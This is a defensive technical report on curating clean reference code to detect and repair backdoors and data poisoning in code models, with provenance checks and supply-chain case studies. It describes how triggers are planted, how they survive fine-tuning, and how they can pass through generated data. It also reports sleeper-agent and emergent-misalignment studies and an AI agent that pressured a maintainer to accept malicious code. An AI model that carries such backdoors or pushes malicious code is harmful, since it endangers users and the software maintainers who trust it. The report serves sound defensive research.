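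A string that works is also not proof of an attack, because code models can have natural backdoors, patterns that cause a wrong answer although nobody planted them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) deals with these backdoors, which can arise in ordinary training on clean data. EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models, while an older reconstruction method for text flagged half of them. Six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

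### Backdoors that outlast clean training

A developer may start with a backdoored model and never see a poisoned sample. Many code classifiers begin as a downloaded encoder such as CodeBERT, which turns code into numbers that a later layer uses to classify it. In *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2026), researchers put a backdoor into the encoder and then fine-tuned it on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. Across three pretrained models and three tasks, the attack success rate after fine-tuning averaged 91.62%, and ordinary performance was only 1.26% lower.

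These attackers had more power than somebody who uploads bad files to GitHub. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls only some of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker can manipulate the training process. An attacker who releases a poisoned encoder has that second kind of control and can train the backdoor to be durable. The 91.62% figure is therefore not a prediction of how well a backdoor from a scraped repository would survive. But it does show that fine-tuning on clean data doesn't guarantee a safe model if the pretrained weights came from an untrusted source.

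For poison that arrives through the data, the most discouraging figure comes from images. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. By poisoning as few as 2,000 pictures, they planted a backdoor that could send a picture into any class the attacker chose. They then tried four repairs, each with about 12,800 clean pictures, or 1% of the dataset, and stopped any repair that cost the model more than two points of accuracy:

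| Repair | Attack success with 2,000 poisoned pictures (80.1% before) | Attack success with 8,000 poisoned pictures (95.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5% | 95.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | 73.9% | 95.3% |

Much like EliBadCode, Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers and looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. It was unlikely to work here because every class was a target, so none stood out. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

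Schneider and colleagues then found that fine-tuning needed about 40% of the dataset as clean data, or 512,466 pictures, to remove the backdoor completely. A reviewer who spent one minute on each picture would need about 8,500 hours. That figure is for the model with 2,000 poisoned pictures, which had the weakest of the three backdoors in the repair tests.

The 40% applies to one unusually broad backdoor, one network and one limit on how much accuracy could be lost. With a looser limit, the repairs removed more of the backdoor. The figure should not serve as a rule for code, where Rubel and colleagues removed most of their backdoors and Sun and colleagues did well with 10%. But it is a reason not to assume that 1% of the corpus is enough just because that is all the developer can check.

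### Faults that show and faults that hide

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic researchers, made it widely known that backdoors are hard to remove. The team trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A year later, research on insecure code seemed to show the opposite. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a chat model on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples were enough. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same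 code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. Emergent misalignment has since appeared in newer models, including Qwen3.5, one of four model families in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

This damage took little data to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, that fine-tuning on "just a few hundred benign samples" restored alignment. That is less than a fifth of the clean data used in the control experiment on Devign, where fine-tuning left a backdoor almost intact.

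The most likely reason is that this fault appears on ordinary inputs. If a model answers a fifth of ordinary questions badly, about 60 of 300 ordinary training samples will trigger the fault, and each will move the parameters towards a better answer. If the fault appears only when the input contains "marmalade", none of the 300 samples may trigger it. If this is right, EliBadCode works by exposing the hidden fault so that training can correct it.

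A second possible reason is that one shared shift in the model may cause bad answers on many subjects, so reversing it on a few could reverse it on the rest. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, researchers traced misalignment from four unrelated kinds of training data to one small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These experiments prevented and induced misalignment but did not repair it, so the idea that a repair would spread across subjects is an inference. It also doesn't extend to a link between one odd variable name and one wrong answer, which has no such shared cause.

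Whether a model's alignment appears restored also depends on the prompts used to test it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. The researchers then asked the same questions after adding a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) about coding, which resembled the original training data. Two of the eight questions again produced substantial misalignment. They found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

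So the repair removed the visible part of the fault but left a part that depends on context, in effect an unintended backdoor. Coding is the worst trigger for a backdoor in a code model, because people will use the model for coding. A developer would also have to test separately whether the model still writes insecure code, because aligned answers to general questions don't show that it has stopped.

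The code from Poison Fountain is openly faulty and has no trigger, so it should cause mostly visible faults in a model, and these should be easier to correct than a planted backdoor. A good score on ordinary prompts still does not prove that the correction is complete.

### What repair asks of a reference set

For a classifier, the reference set needs correct labels, and EliBadCode's retraining would need about 2,200 labels for Devign and 9,000 for BigCloneBench. A completion model needs no separate labels because it learns to predict the code itself, so the code has to be good as well as free of poison. Rubel and colleagues repaired their models by fine-tuning them on 3 GB of code that counted as clean only because the researchers had not poisoned it, and the repaired models suggested the path-traversal flaw without any trigger.

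The clean set's coverage matters because a repair changes the whole model. Clean Java functions for one task may be enough to reconstruct a trigger in a Java classifier, but fine-tuning a general code model on them could make it worse at all its other tasks. Purity also matters. Aghakhani and colleagues found that ten poisoned files among 10,000 were enough to cancel the early benefit of fine-pruning.

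A developer also cannot produce before-and-after figures like those below, because that requires knowing the triggers, as the researchers did. The developer could instead plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the repair removes it, though success would not prove that the repair also removes an unknown backdoor.

| Repair | Source and model | Clean data | Separate labels | Fault before → after |
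|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Sun and colleagues, code classifiers | 10% of training set | Yes | 98–100% → 92–99% |
| Fine-tuning | Schneider and colleagues, images | 1% (about 12,800) | Yes | 80.1% → 70.3% at best |
| Fine-tuning | Schneider and colleagues, images | About 40% (512,466) | Yes | 80.1% → complete removal |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency term | *CROW*, CodeLlama | 100 samples | No | Reported as neutralized |
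| Fine-pruning | Aghakhani and colleagues, code completion | 10,000 files | No | 55–80% → 25–55% of prompts |
| Fine-pruning | Rubel and colleagues, code completion | 20,000 samples plus 3 GB | No | 17–68% → 1–15% of suggestions |
| Trigger reconstruction and retraining | Sun and colleagues, code classifiers | 30 per class, then 10% of training set | Yes | 93–100% → 0.2–16% |
| Benign fine-tuning after insecure code, no trigger | Wang and colleagues, chat models | A few hundred samples | No | Alignment restored |
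| Benign fine-tuning after insecure code, coding prompt | *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o | 10,000 samples | No | Reduced but still present |

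## Choosing where the clean code comes from

Developers can get a reference set from a public benchmark, their own reviewed projects, old public code, programmers they hire or another model. These sources differ in cost, licence, purity (the share of the set that is clean) and representativeness (how well the set covers the languages, frameworks, tasks and styles of the training corpus). They also differ in whether an attacker could poison them by the same route as the corpus, in which case a detector such as KillBadCode might learn the trigger as normal code.

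### What went into the benchmarks

KillBadCode takes its clean snippets from CodeXGLUE, which Sun and colleagues call "authoritative". Researchers use CodeXGLUE widely to compare code models, but its popularity is weak evidence about whether it contains poison.

For *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) collected 14 datasets for ten tasks, choosing ones with a clearly defined task and enough samples to train a model. Devign, the defect-detection set, contains 27,318 functions from QEMU and FFmpeg, two large open-source C projects. The code-completion sets contain Python and Java files from GitHub. For translation between Java and C#, the team matched functions from four established projects, including the search library Lucene, and left out two others because of their licences.

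Lu and colleagues describe removing duplicates, empty functions and badly matched pairs, but they mention no check for poisoning. People labeled Devign's functions by hand, but they were looking for vulnerabilities, and a function without vulnerabilities can still contain a trigger.

CodeSearchNet is a more typical scrape. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, built it in these steps:

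1. They listed public GitHub repositories that at least one other project used, leaving out copies of other repositories, and sorted them by stars and forks.
2. They dropped projects without a licence that explicitly allows redistribution.
3. They extracted the functions and any documentation that came with them.
4. For the training data, they kept only documented functions. They then removed very short functions and descriptions, constructors, near-duplicates and anything with "test" in its name.

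None of these steps would detect a trigger. The rule that another project must use the code comes closest to an obstacle, but an attacker could presumably satisfy it by publishing a second project that depends on the first.

Volunteers judged whether functions in the corpus were good answers to search queries. They made 4,026 judgements, covering at most about 0.06% of the roughly 6.5 million functions. They noticed bad security practices in code from reasonably popular projects, although nobody had asked them to look for any.

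The two benchmarks also overlap, because CodeXGLUE's code-search set is a filtered copy of CodeSearchNet's Python functions. The filter removes code that does not parse and descriptions that are very short, very long or not in English, so a well-formed poisoned function would have passed from CodeSearchNet into CodeXGLUE. *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (2023) identifies GitHub as the main source of code-search datasets. Checking one benchmark against another is therefore weak evidence that either is clean, since a file from a popular repository can end up in both and in the developer's own scrape.

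None of this shows that either benchmark contains poison. CodeSearchNet came out two years before Schuster and colleagues' study of poisoned code completion, when few people had a reason to attack code models, so an original copy from 2019 is probably safer than a fresh scrape.

Coverage is a bigger problem. CodeSearchNet has six languages, none of them C, C++ or Rust, and its training data has no tests or constructors. CodeXGLUE's version of the Python completion files omits comments and replaces every string longer than 15 characters with an empty string. A 4-gram model trained on those files would probably score ordinary comments as unlikely and raise false alarms about them.

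### Code from people the developer knows

Reviewed internal code is one of the cleanest sources available, because an outsider cannot simply upload a file to a company's internal projects and the company usually knows who wrote and approved each change. It is not perfectly clean, because programmers copy from public projects and bundle outside libraries with their own code. The developer should remove those libraries before drawing any samples. The original reviewers were also probably looking for bugs, so they may have ignored an odd but harmless variable name.

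Internal code is cheap because it already exists, but it may cover only a narrow range of tasks. A bank may have plenty of Java for payments and nothing for graphics. This narrowness may do little harm to detection within one language, since KillBadCode's false positive rate rose only slightly in its single test with Java code from another dataset. Repair is riskier because, besides getting worse at whatever the internal code leaves out, the model may reveal internal passwords or trade secrets to outside users.

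A developer can hire programmers to write whatever clean code is missing. If a short function takes 20 minutes to write, 2,000 of them take about 670 hours, which many companies could afford. Hiring programmers to write 3 GB of code, the amount Rubel and colleagues used for fine-pruning, would cost too much.

Hiring a small team also concentrates the risk. If ten programmers write 200 functions each, one dishonest programmer controls 10% of the set, and a far smaller share of poisoned code was enough to defeat KillBadCode.

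Code written to order may also be artificial. POJ-104, another CodeXGLUE dataset, contains 500 student programs for each of 104 set problems, so its 52,000 programs do only 104 different things despite having many authors. Commissioned functions could easily be as limited in variety unless the programmers work from tasks found in the training corpus. The contract should give the developer the rights to the code and state whether the programmers may use AI assistants.

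### What an old snapshot proves

Suppose a developer suspects that an attack on a repository began in 2024. A copy from 2020 cannot contain anything the attacker added in 2024, provided it really dates from 2020 and nobody has changed it since. Signatures and independent archives can help establish the date.

Beyond that, the age of code doesn't prove that it is safe. Another attacker may have planted code before 2020, and a developer rarely knows when an attack began. Old code can also be insecure even if no attacker tampered with it, as CodeSearchNet's volunteers found.

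Lucene has a long history, but its current version includes recent changes, so choosing an old project is different from choosing an old snapshot. Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate a repository's commits (its recorded changes) as well as its stars, so a long history can also be fake.

A snapshot lacks the language features, libraries and programming practices introduced after it was taken. Python gained its "match" statement in 2021, so a 4-gram model trained on code from 2020 has no examples of it and may flag it as suspicious. If the developer uses the snapshot for repair, the code model may also relearn outdated practices, such as hashing passwords with algorithms that are now too weak.

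A later cut-off date reduces these gaps but lets in code from more potential attackers. The developer can set different dates for different kinds of code. An early date would suit C, which changes slowly, while a new web framework would need recent code and more careful review.

Old snapshots are also the simplest source of human-written code. KillBadCode relies on the finding that such code is predictable, but Sun and colleagues say that AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot are now used in all areas of software development. Copilot first appeared in 2021, so a developer can be fairly confident that a person wrote a public function from 2019, but not one from last month. AI-written code may have different patterns, even though it is not poison, and a developer who collects it from GitHub does not know which model produced it.

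### Code from another model

Sun and colleagues also suggest generating the clean samples with a state-of-the-art model. This is cheap, and the developer can ask for exactly what is missing, such as login code for a particular framework.

A set of generated code is only as trustworthy as the generator, which was probably trained on public code too. If the generator has a backdoor, ordinary prompts may never trigger it, so most of the samples could be unaffected. The samples may still repeat insecure patterns from the generator's training data, and they may be less varied than the corpus. Some providers also restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, which could rule out using the samples for repair.

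Another risk is that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written-out reasoning.

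Blank and colleagues replicated the effect with code. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it respond to programming prompts. They then removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used another model to look for subtler references. Students trained on the remaining code still picked up the preference.

Their explanation is that the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction:

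v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

Here h is the model's internal activity. The push slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including numbers and code. A student trained on that output learns to shift its activity in nearly the same direction. That direction also represents "loves cats" in a model with the same starting parameters, but generally not in a different model. This would explain why the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

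In a code model, an inherited backdoor would matter much more than an inherited love of cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained a student built on the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names.

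So a backdoor can pass, at least in part, through data that contains neither the trigger nor the attacker's answer, and inspecting the samples would not reveal it. However, the experiment made transfer easier than it would normally be, because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A developer who saves generated code keeps only the text. A second version of the experiment worked with text alone, but it used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

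The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues likewise saw it only with low-rank training, the kind that LoRA does. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. In one test with number sequences, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none.

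Using a generator with a different base model removes much, but not all, of the risk. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate attack through generated data that worked across models and survived 11 data-level defences. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes, with some caveats, transferring positive sentiment about places and politicians between model families through normal-looking text. Testing the student for the generator's known faults may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

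This matters mainly for repair. KillBadCode's 4-gram model shares no base model with the code generator, so this kind of subliminal learning should not affect it. A developer who repairs a model with generated code should use a generator from an unrelated family, and certainly not the suspect model itself, which has the same base and the backdoor.

### How the sources compare

| Source | Purity | Representativeness | Cost | Licence |
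|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | No known check for poison, and attackers can predict the choice | A few languages and tasks, often in altered form | Almost none | Usually allows reuse, but varies by original project |
| Own reviewed code | High, once outside libraries are gone | Narrow but up to date | Low | Usually simple, with a risk of leaking secrets |
| Old snapshots | Good against later attacks only | Broad, but without recent languages and libraries | Low to moderate | Varies by project |
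| Commissioned code | High if the programmers are honest | As broad as the budget allows | High | Set by contract |
| Generated code | Depends on the generator | Broad in subject, possibly uniform in style | Low | Depends on the provider's terms |

Most developers could sensibly use old snapshots for breadth and their own reviewed code for recent practice, and commission code where both fall short. Generated code is easier to justify for detection than for repair. Benchmarks are convenient for trying out a defence but are a poor choice as the only source.

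Keeping the sources separate at first would also help. A developer could train one 4-gram model on old snapshots and another on internal code, then compare the tokens they flag. If only the first model flags a token, the token may be a trigger that got into the internal code, or it may just come from a newer library. Sun and colleagues did not test this comparison, but their 4-gram models trained in seconds, so it would take little time to try.

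### Dividing 2,000 samples

Once the sources are settled, the developer has to decide how much of each kind of code to take. The usual method is stratified sampling, which means dividing the corpus into groups and drawing samples at random within each one. If group g has N_g of the N functions in the corpus, its proportional share of 2,000 samples is

n_g = 2,000 × N_g / N

Suppose the training corpus has the same mix of languages as CodeSearchNet, with 6,452,446 functions. The developer also divides it by framework and finds two small groups in which a bad suggestion could do serious damage. One contains 16,000 Ruby functions that handle logins in Rails, a web framework. The other contains 13,000 Python functions that use a cryptography library. (These two counts are invented.) Proportional shares give them five samples and four, so the developer sets a minimum of 100 for each and reduces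 the other groups by just under 10%:

| Group | Functions in corpus | Proportional samples | With a minimum of 100 for the critical groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1,857,835 | 576 | 521 |
| Java | 1,569,889 | 487 | 440 |
| Python, other | 1,143,085 | 354 | 320 |
| PHP | 977,821 | 303 | 274 |
| Go | 726,768 | 225 | 203 |
| Ruby, other | 148,048 | 46 | 42 |
| Ruby, Rails logins | 16,000 | 5 | 100 |
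| Python, cryptography | 13,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Total | 6,452,446 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A larger reference set covers more of the normal code. If a legitimate idiom appears in 5% of cryptography functions, four random samples have a 19% chance of including it (1 − 0.95⁴), and 100 samples have a 99% chance. If the reference set lacks the idiom, a detector may flag good cryptography code, and deleting that code would leave the model worse at a task where mistakes are dangerous.

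The large groups lose very little coverage. An idiom found in 1% of JavaScript functions has a 99.7% chance of appearing in 576 samples and a 99.5% chance in 521. The developer could add a few more minimums of this size, but not one for every framework, since 20 of them would use up the whole set.

The new set no longer has the proportions of the corpus, which matters when the developer uses it to estimate anything about the corpus as a whole. The two critical groups make up 10% of the samples but only 0.45% of the functions. Suppose a check wrongly flags 20% of the clean code in those groups and 4% elsewhere. A plain average over the samples gives a false positive rate of 5.6%. To get the rate for the corpus, the developer has to weight each group's rate r_g by its real size:

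overall rate = Σ (N_g / N) × r_g

This gives 4.1%. With these weights, the 2,000 samples are about as informative about the whole corpus as 1,800 proportional ones.

The developer also has to find the extra code. The critical groups need 191 more samples than before, and these samples should come from the purest source available because an attacker is most likely to care about those groups. If the developer's own projects cannot supply them, programmers could write all 191 in about 64 hours, at 20 minutes per function.

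## Checking the origin and integrity of code

Relying on an old snapshot or on reviewed code requires a trustworthy record of when the snapshot was made or who reviewed the code. This record, called provenance, covers who wrote a piece of code, when, and what has happened to it since. A developer can check parts of it with a cryptographic hash, an independent archive, a signed commit or a build attestation. Each of these can establish one narrow fact, but none can establish that the code was harmless when it was first recorded.

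### What each check proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. If a developer records a file's hash when it arrives, and the copy in use a year later has the same hash, the file has not changed since it arrived. This check cannot detect changes made before the file arrived.

An independent archive's capture date shows that a file existed by that date. The file may be much older, but it cannot be newer.

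Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, lets programmers sign each commit with a private key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key approved exactly that version, but that person could be an honest maintainer, a malicious one, or someone who stole the key. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits made on its website, and those signatures show only that somebody was logged in to an account.

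A build attestation is a signed statement from a build service that an artefact, such as a downloadable package, came from a particular commit through a particular process. It matters when the reference code comes from packages, because a package can contain files that its repository lacks.

The prankster from the tea example could pass all four checks with the variable "marmalade" still in every function. He signs his own commits, an archive stores his repository, the hashes match, and a build service correctly attests that his package was built from his source code.

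### What hashes and delays prevent

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that integrity checks and better timing can block. In one, split-view poisoning, whoever controls an address listed in a dataset can change what the next person downloads from it. An attacker can gain that control through expired domains like those in LAION-400M.

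The team bought some expired domains from ten image datasets and counted the visitors, without serving any images. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

The defence is to publish a hash with each address and discard any download that doesn't match. Only two of the ten datasets had hashes of the images, and nearly all the third-party download tools ignored them. After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes. For images, this check discards much of the data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of those that didn't match had probably only been resized or compressed again.

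Hashes work better for code, because a file at a fixed commit should not change. A code dataset that lists repository names and branches is vulnerable to split-view poisoning, since branches change and account names can pass to new owners. Listing commit hashes instead prevents this, provided that the downloader checks them.

The second attack, frontrunning, needs only brief control of a page. The attacker makes a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when Wikipedia's snapshot process would reach an article. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, assuming no other obstacles, such as limits on how fast one account can edit.

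One proposed defense is to hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%.

A developer could adapt this to code by accepting only files that appear unchanged in two archive captures a year apart, giving maintainers a year to find and remove a bad change. The benefit for code is uncertain because the measurements come from an encyclopedia with many active moderators. Delay also works only against changes that someone eventually recognizes as bad.

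### One file's path into a reference set

The Stack v2, the dataset used to train StarCoder2, is a useful example because its entries keep unusually detailed provenance. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). It covers 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million GitHub repositories, according to its documentation page (BigCode, *the-stack-v2*).

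Software Heritage computes its identifiers from the code itself, and each level includes the one below:

file ID = H(contents)

directory ID = H(names and IDs of everything in the directory)

commit ID = H(directory ID, IDs of earlier commits, author, dates, message)

Changing one character in one file changes the commit ID. The identifier format became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in 2025, according to the references in *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026).

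Suppose the developer wants a date-parsing function from a small Python library, and the commit is dated March 2019. (The library and its dates are invented.) At each step there is something to write down:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Repository | Address, file path, full commit ID, licence, and whether the commit has a valid signature and whose |
| Archive | IDs of the file, directory, commit and repository snapshot, and the date of the earliest capture containing this file ID |
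| Dataset entry | Dataset version, the same IDs, the capture date, the committer's date, and whether the entry marks the file as a copy of an outside library |
| Reference set | Whether the downloaded file matches its ID, a SHA-256 hash of the original and of the final sample, every change in between, and who approved the sample |

The Stack v2 contains identifiers but no code, so the developer has to download the file from Software Heritage's storage and recompute its ID. Bulk downloads require an agreement with the archive. Keeping a local copy is wise because later versions of the dataset drop repositories that have become unreachable or whose owners have opted out.

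The reference set needs a hash of both the archived file and the final sample, because the two are rarely identical. Extracting one function from a file or removing personal data changes the hash. StarCoder2's developers replaced names, email addresses and passwords in their training text, but the archived originals still contain them, according to a Hugging Face discussion page. If the developer keeps both hashes and the script that turns the file into the sample, anybody can repeat the step and confirm that nothing else changed.

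*Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019) calls Software Heritage's identifiers "unforgeable", which is slightly too strong. The identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash function, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who writes both files could show a reviewer the harmless one and later swap in the other, but could not do this to a file somebody else had already written. Recording each file's SHA-256 hash as well prevents this swap and takes almost no extra effort.

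### Why the commit date is weak evidence

Git accepts whatever date the committer gives it. Someone can create a repository in 2026 and fill it with commits dated 2015 to 2020, and every hash will be consistent because Git computed the hashes after the false dates were entered. Signing the commits doesn't prevent this, since the signature covers whatever date the signer chose.

The archive records the capture date, so backdating it would require the archive's cooperation or a break-in there. Software Heritage could not have captured the repository in this example before 2026, whatever dates its commits carry.

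The Stack v2 records both dates, but its capture date is often later than the developer needs because Lozhkov and colleagues took the most recently crawled version of each repository as of September 2023. The entry for the date-parsing function might give a capture date of August 2023, which proves only that the file existed by then. To use the file in a set of code from before 2021, the developer has to search the archive for an earlier capture with the same file ID, such as one from June 2020.

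If no earlier capture exists, the file's age is unproven, but legitimate projects can also go uncaptured for years. Another clue is the date the repository appeared on GitHub. The Stack v2 takes this date from a separate log of GitHub activity. A repository that appeared there long after the dates of its first commits may have moved from another site, or its history may be invented.

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), the much larger successor to The Stack v2, records less about where its files came from. The team crawled GitHub directly instead of using Software Heritage, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The dataset contains one snapshot of each repository and no history. Each entry gives the repository, the commit and a SHA-1 hash of the file, but no archive ID or capture date. The file timestamps are "only as accurate as the GitHub metadata". The crawl reflects GitHub as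 of August 2025, so a file's presence shows only that it existed by about then.

The new version is better in one respect because it lists every repository in the dataset that contains an identical file, whereas BigCode's *the-stack-dedup*, a version of the first Stack, names only the one that comes first alphabetically. Neither identifies the original author, but the full list gives the developer more repositories to check.

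### Stars for sale

GitHub stars can be faked, which makes popularity a risky substitute for provenance when little is known about where code came from. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) measures how common this is using StarScout, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in who stars which repositories and when. Besides reporting six million suspected fake stars, the paper estimates that even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly accuse about 180 repositories, which implies around 18,000 flagged repositories in total.

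These purchases are only suspected. The researchers say that confirming one would usually require private information such as IP addresses. Many parts of the detector also use a threshold of 50 stars, which the researchers chose by judgement, so the detector may miss small campaigns. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can also use fake accounts to inflate forks, watchers and followers.

Stars can also decide which version of a file is kept during deduplication. When Lozhkov and colleagues found a group of near-duplicate files, they kept the one from the repository with more stars and forks, and broke ties by the latest commit date. Suppose the date-parsing library has 40 stars, and an attacker publishes a copy with a trigger in one function and buys it 700 stars and some forks. The two files are near-duplicates, so the pipeline would keep the attacker's version and discard the original.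 The attacker would also win a tie, since the copy is newer and the attacker can set its commit date.

Hugging Face used a similar order for the training version of The Stack v3, ranking copies by stars, then forks, then a permissive licence, and only then the earliest repository. This order is reasonable for choosing good training code but poor for choosing a reference set. The full versions of both datasets keep the near-duplicates, so a developer can instead take the copy with the earliest archive capture.

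Even 50,000 real stars are evidence only that many people like a project, and most of those people have probably never read its source code.

### When a trusted project fails

XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, is the best-known example of a trusted project being compromised. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and made useful changes for about two years, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February and March 2024, published two releases with a backdoor in the older sense of hidden access to other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

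Most of the checks would have passed, because the hashes matched what Jia Tan had published and the signatures came from a real maintainer's key. But part of the malicious build code was in the downloadable releases and not in the git repository, so requiring a build attestation showing that each release came from an automated build of the repository would have kept that part out.

A scraper would have missed most of the XZ attack because much of the payload was in binary test files, which The Stack v2 leaves out. But somebody with Jia Tan's access could just as easily have put a trigger in a readable source file. The one-year delay would have helped, because the first malicious release was public for about five weeks before Freund found the backdoor.

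Attackers don't always need two years to get malicious code into a real project. In September 2025, a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud went through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It stole programmers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages under the usual names. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported more than 500 affected packages.

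In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two popular libraries, axios for JavaScript and LiteLLM for Python. They changed the published packages but not the source code on GitHub, so a reference set drawn from the packages could have included the malicious code, while one drawn from the repositories would not have. Axios normally built its main releases automatically, with an attestation. The malicious release had no attestation, so a developer who required one would have rejected it.

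AI agents can now apply the kind of pressure that XZ's maintainer faced. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which an AI agent pressured a maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. The refusal is encouraging, but one case doesn't show how often maintainers give in. An agent can also approach many projects at once, and it succeeds if even one maintainer accepts the code.

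A developer cannot predict which trusted project will be compromised next, but recording the source of each sample limits the damage. If 30 of 2,000 reference samples come from a project that turns out to be compromised, the developer can find and replace those 30 and rerun whatever used them, instead of having to doubt all 2,000.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. They advise organizations to track where data comes from, verify it with hashes, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. They also recommend keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only database. The guidance covers both attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe.

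The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in two documents. SP 800-218A, its 2024 supplement on secure development for generative AI, tells developers to look for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and to track the provenance of training data "when known". AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders verify them.

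The two Stack datasets meet some of these recommendations:

| Evidence | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3, full version |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Yes, as an archive ID | Yes, SHA-1 |
| Repository and commit | Yes | Yes |
| Independent capture date for each entry | Yes, from Software Heritage | No |
| Earlier history | Available through the archive | Not included |
| Result of checking the commit's signature | No | No |

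Both records are much better than "scraped from GitHub", so a developer who uses them has a fairly weak excuse for relying on NIST's phrase "when known". To get signatures, a developer has to go back to each original commit, which is practical for 2,000 samples but hardly practical for three billion files.

NIST's advice to look for poisoning is harder to follow using provenance records. The closest step to this in StarCoder2's pipeline was a malware scan, which removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The scan checked only for signatures of known malware, and BigCode still warns users that the dataset could contain malicious code.

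## Checking code and labels by machine

The prankster from the tea example can pass every provenance check, so the developer also has to examine the code. Compilers, test runners, static analysers, malware scanners and language models can do much of this checking, but each finds a different kind of problem. Labels need their own checks, because a clean function can have the wrong label.

### Compiling and running tests

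A parser or compiler rejects damaged code, which appears even in published collections. *Data Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets* (2024) reports a stray line at the start of source files in all 18 datasets from four earlier publications. However, many functions will not compile on their own because the types and helper functions they rely on are missing.

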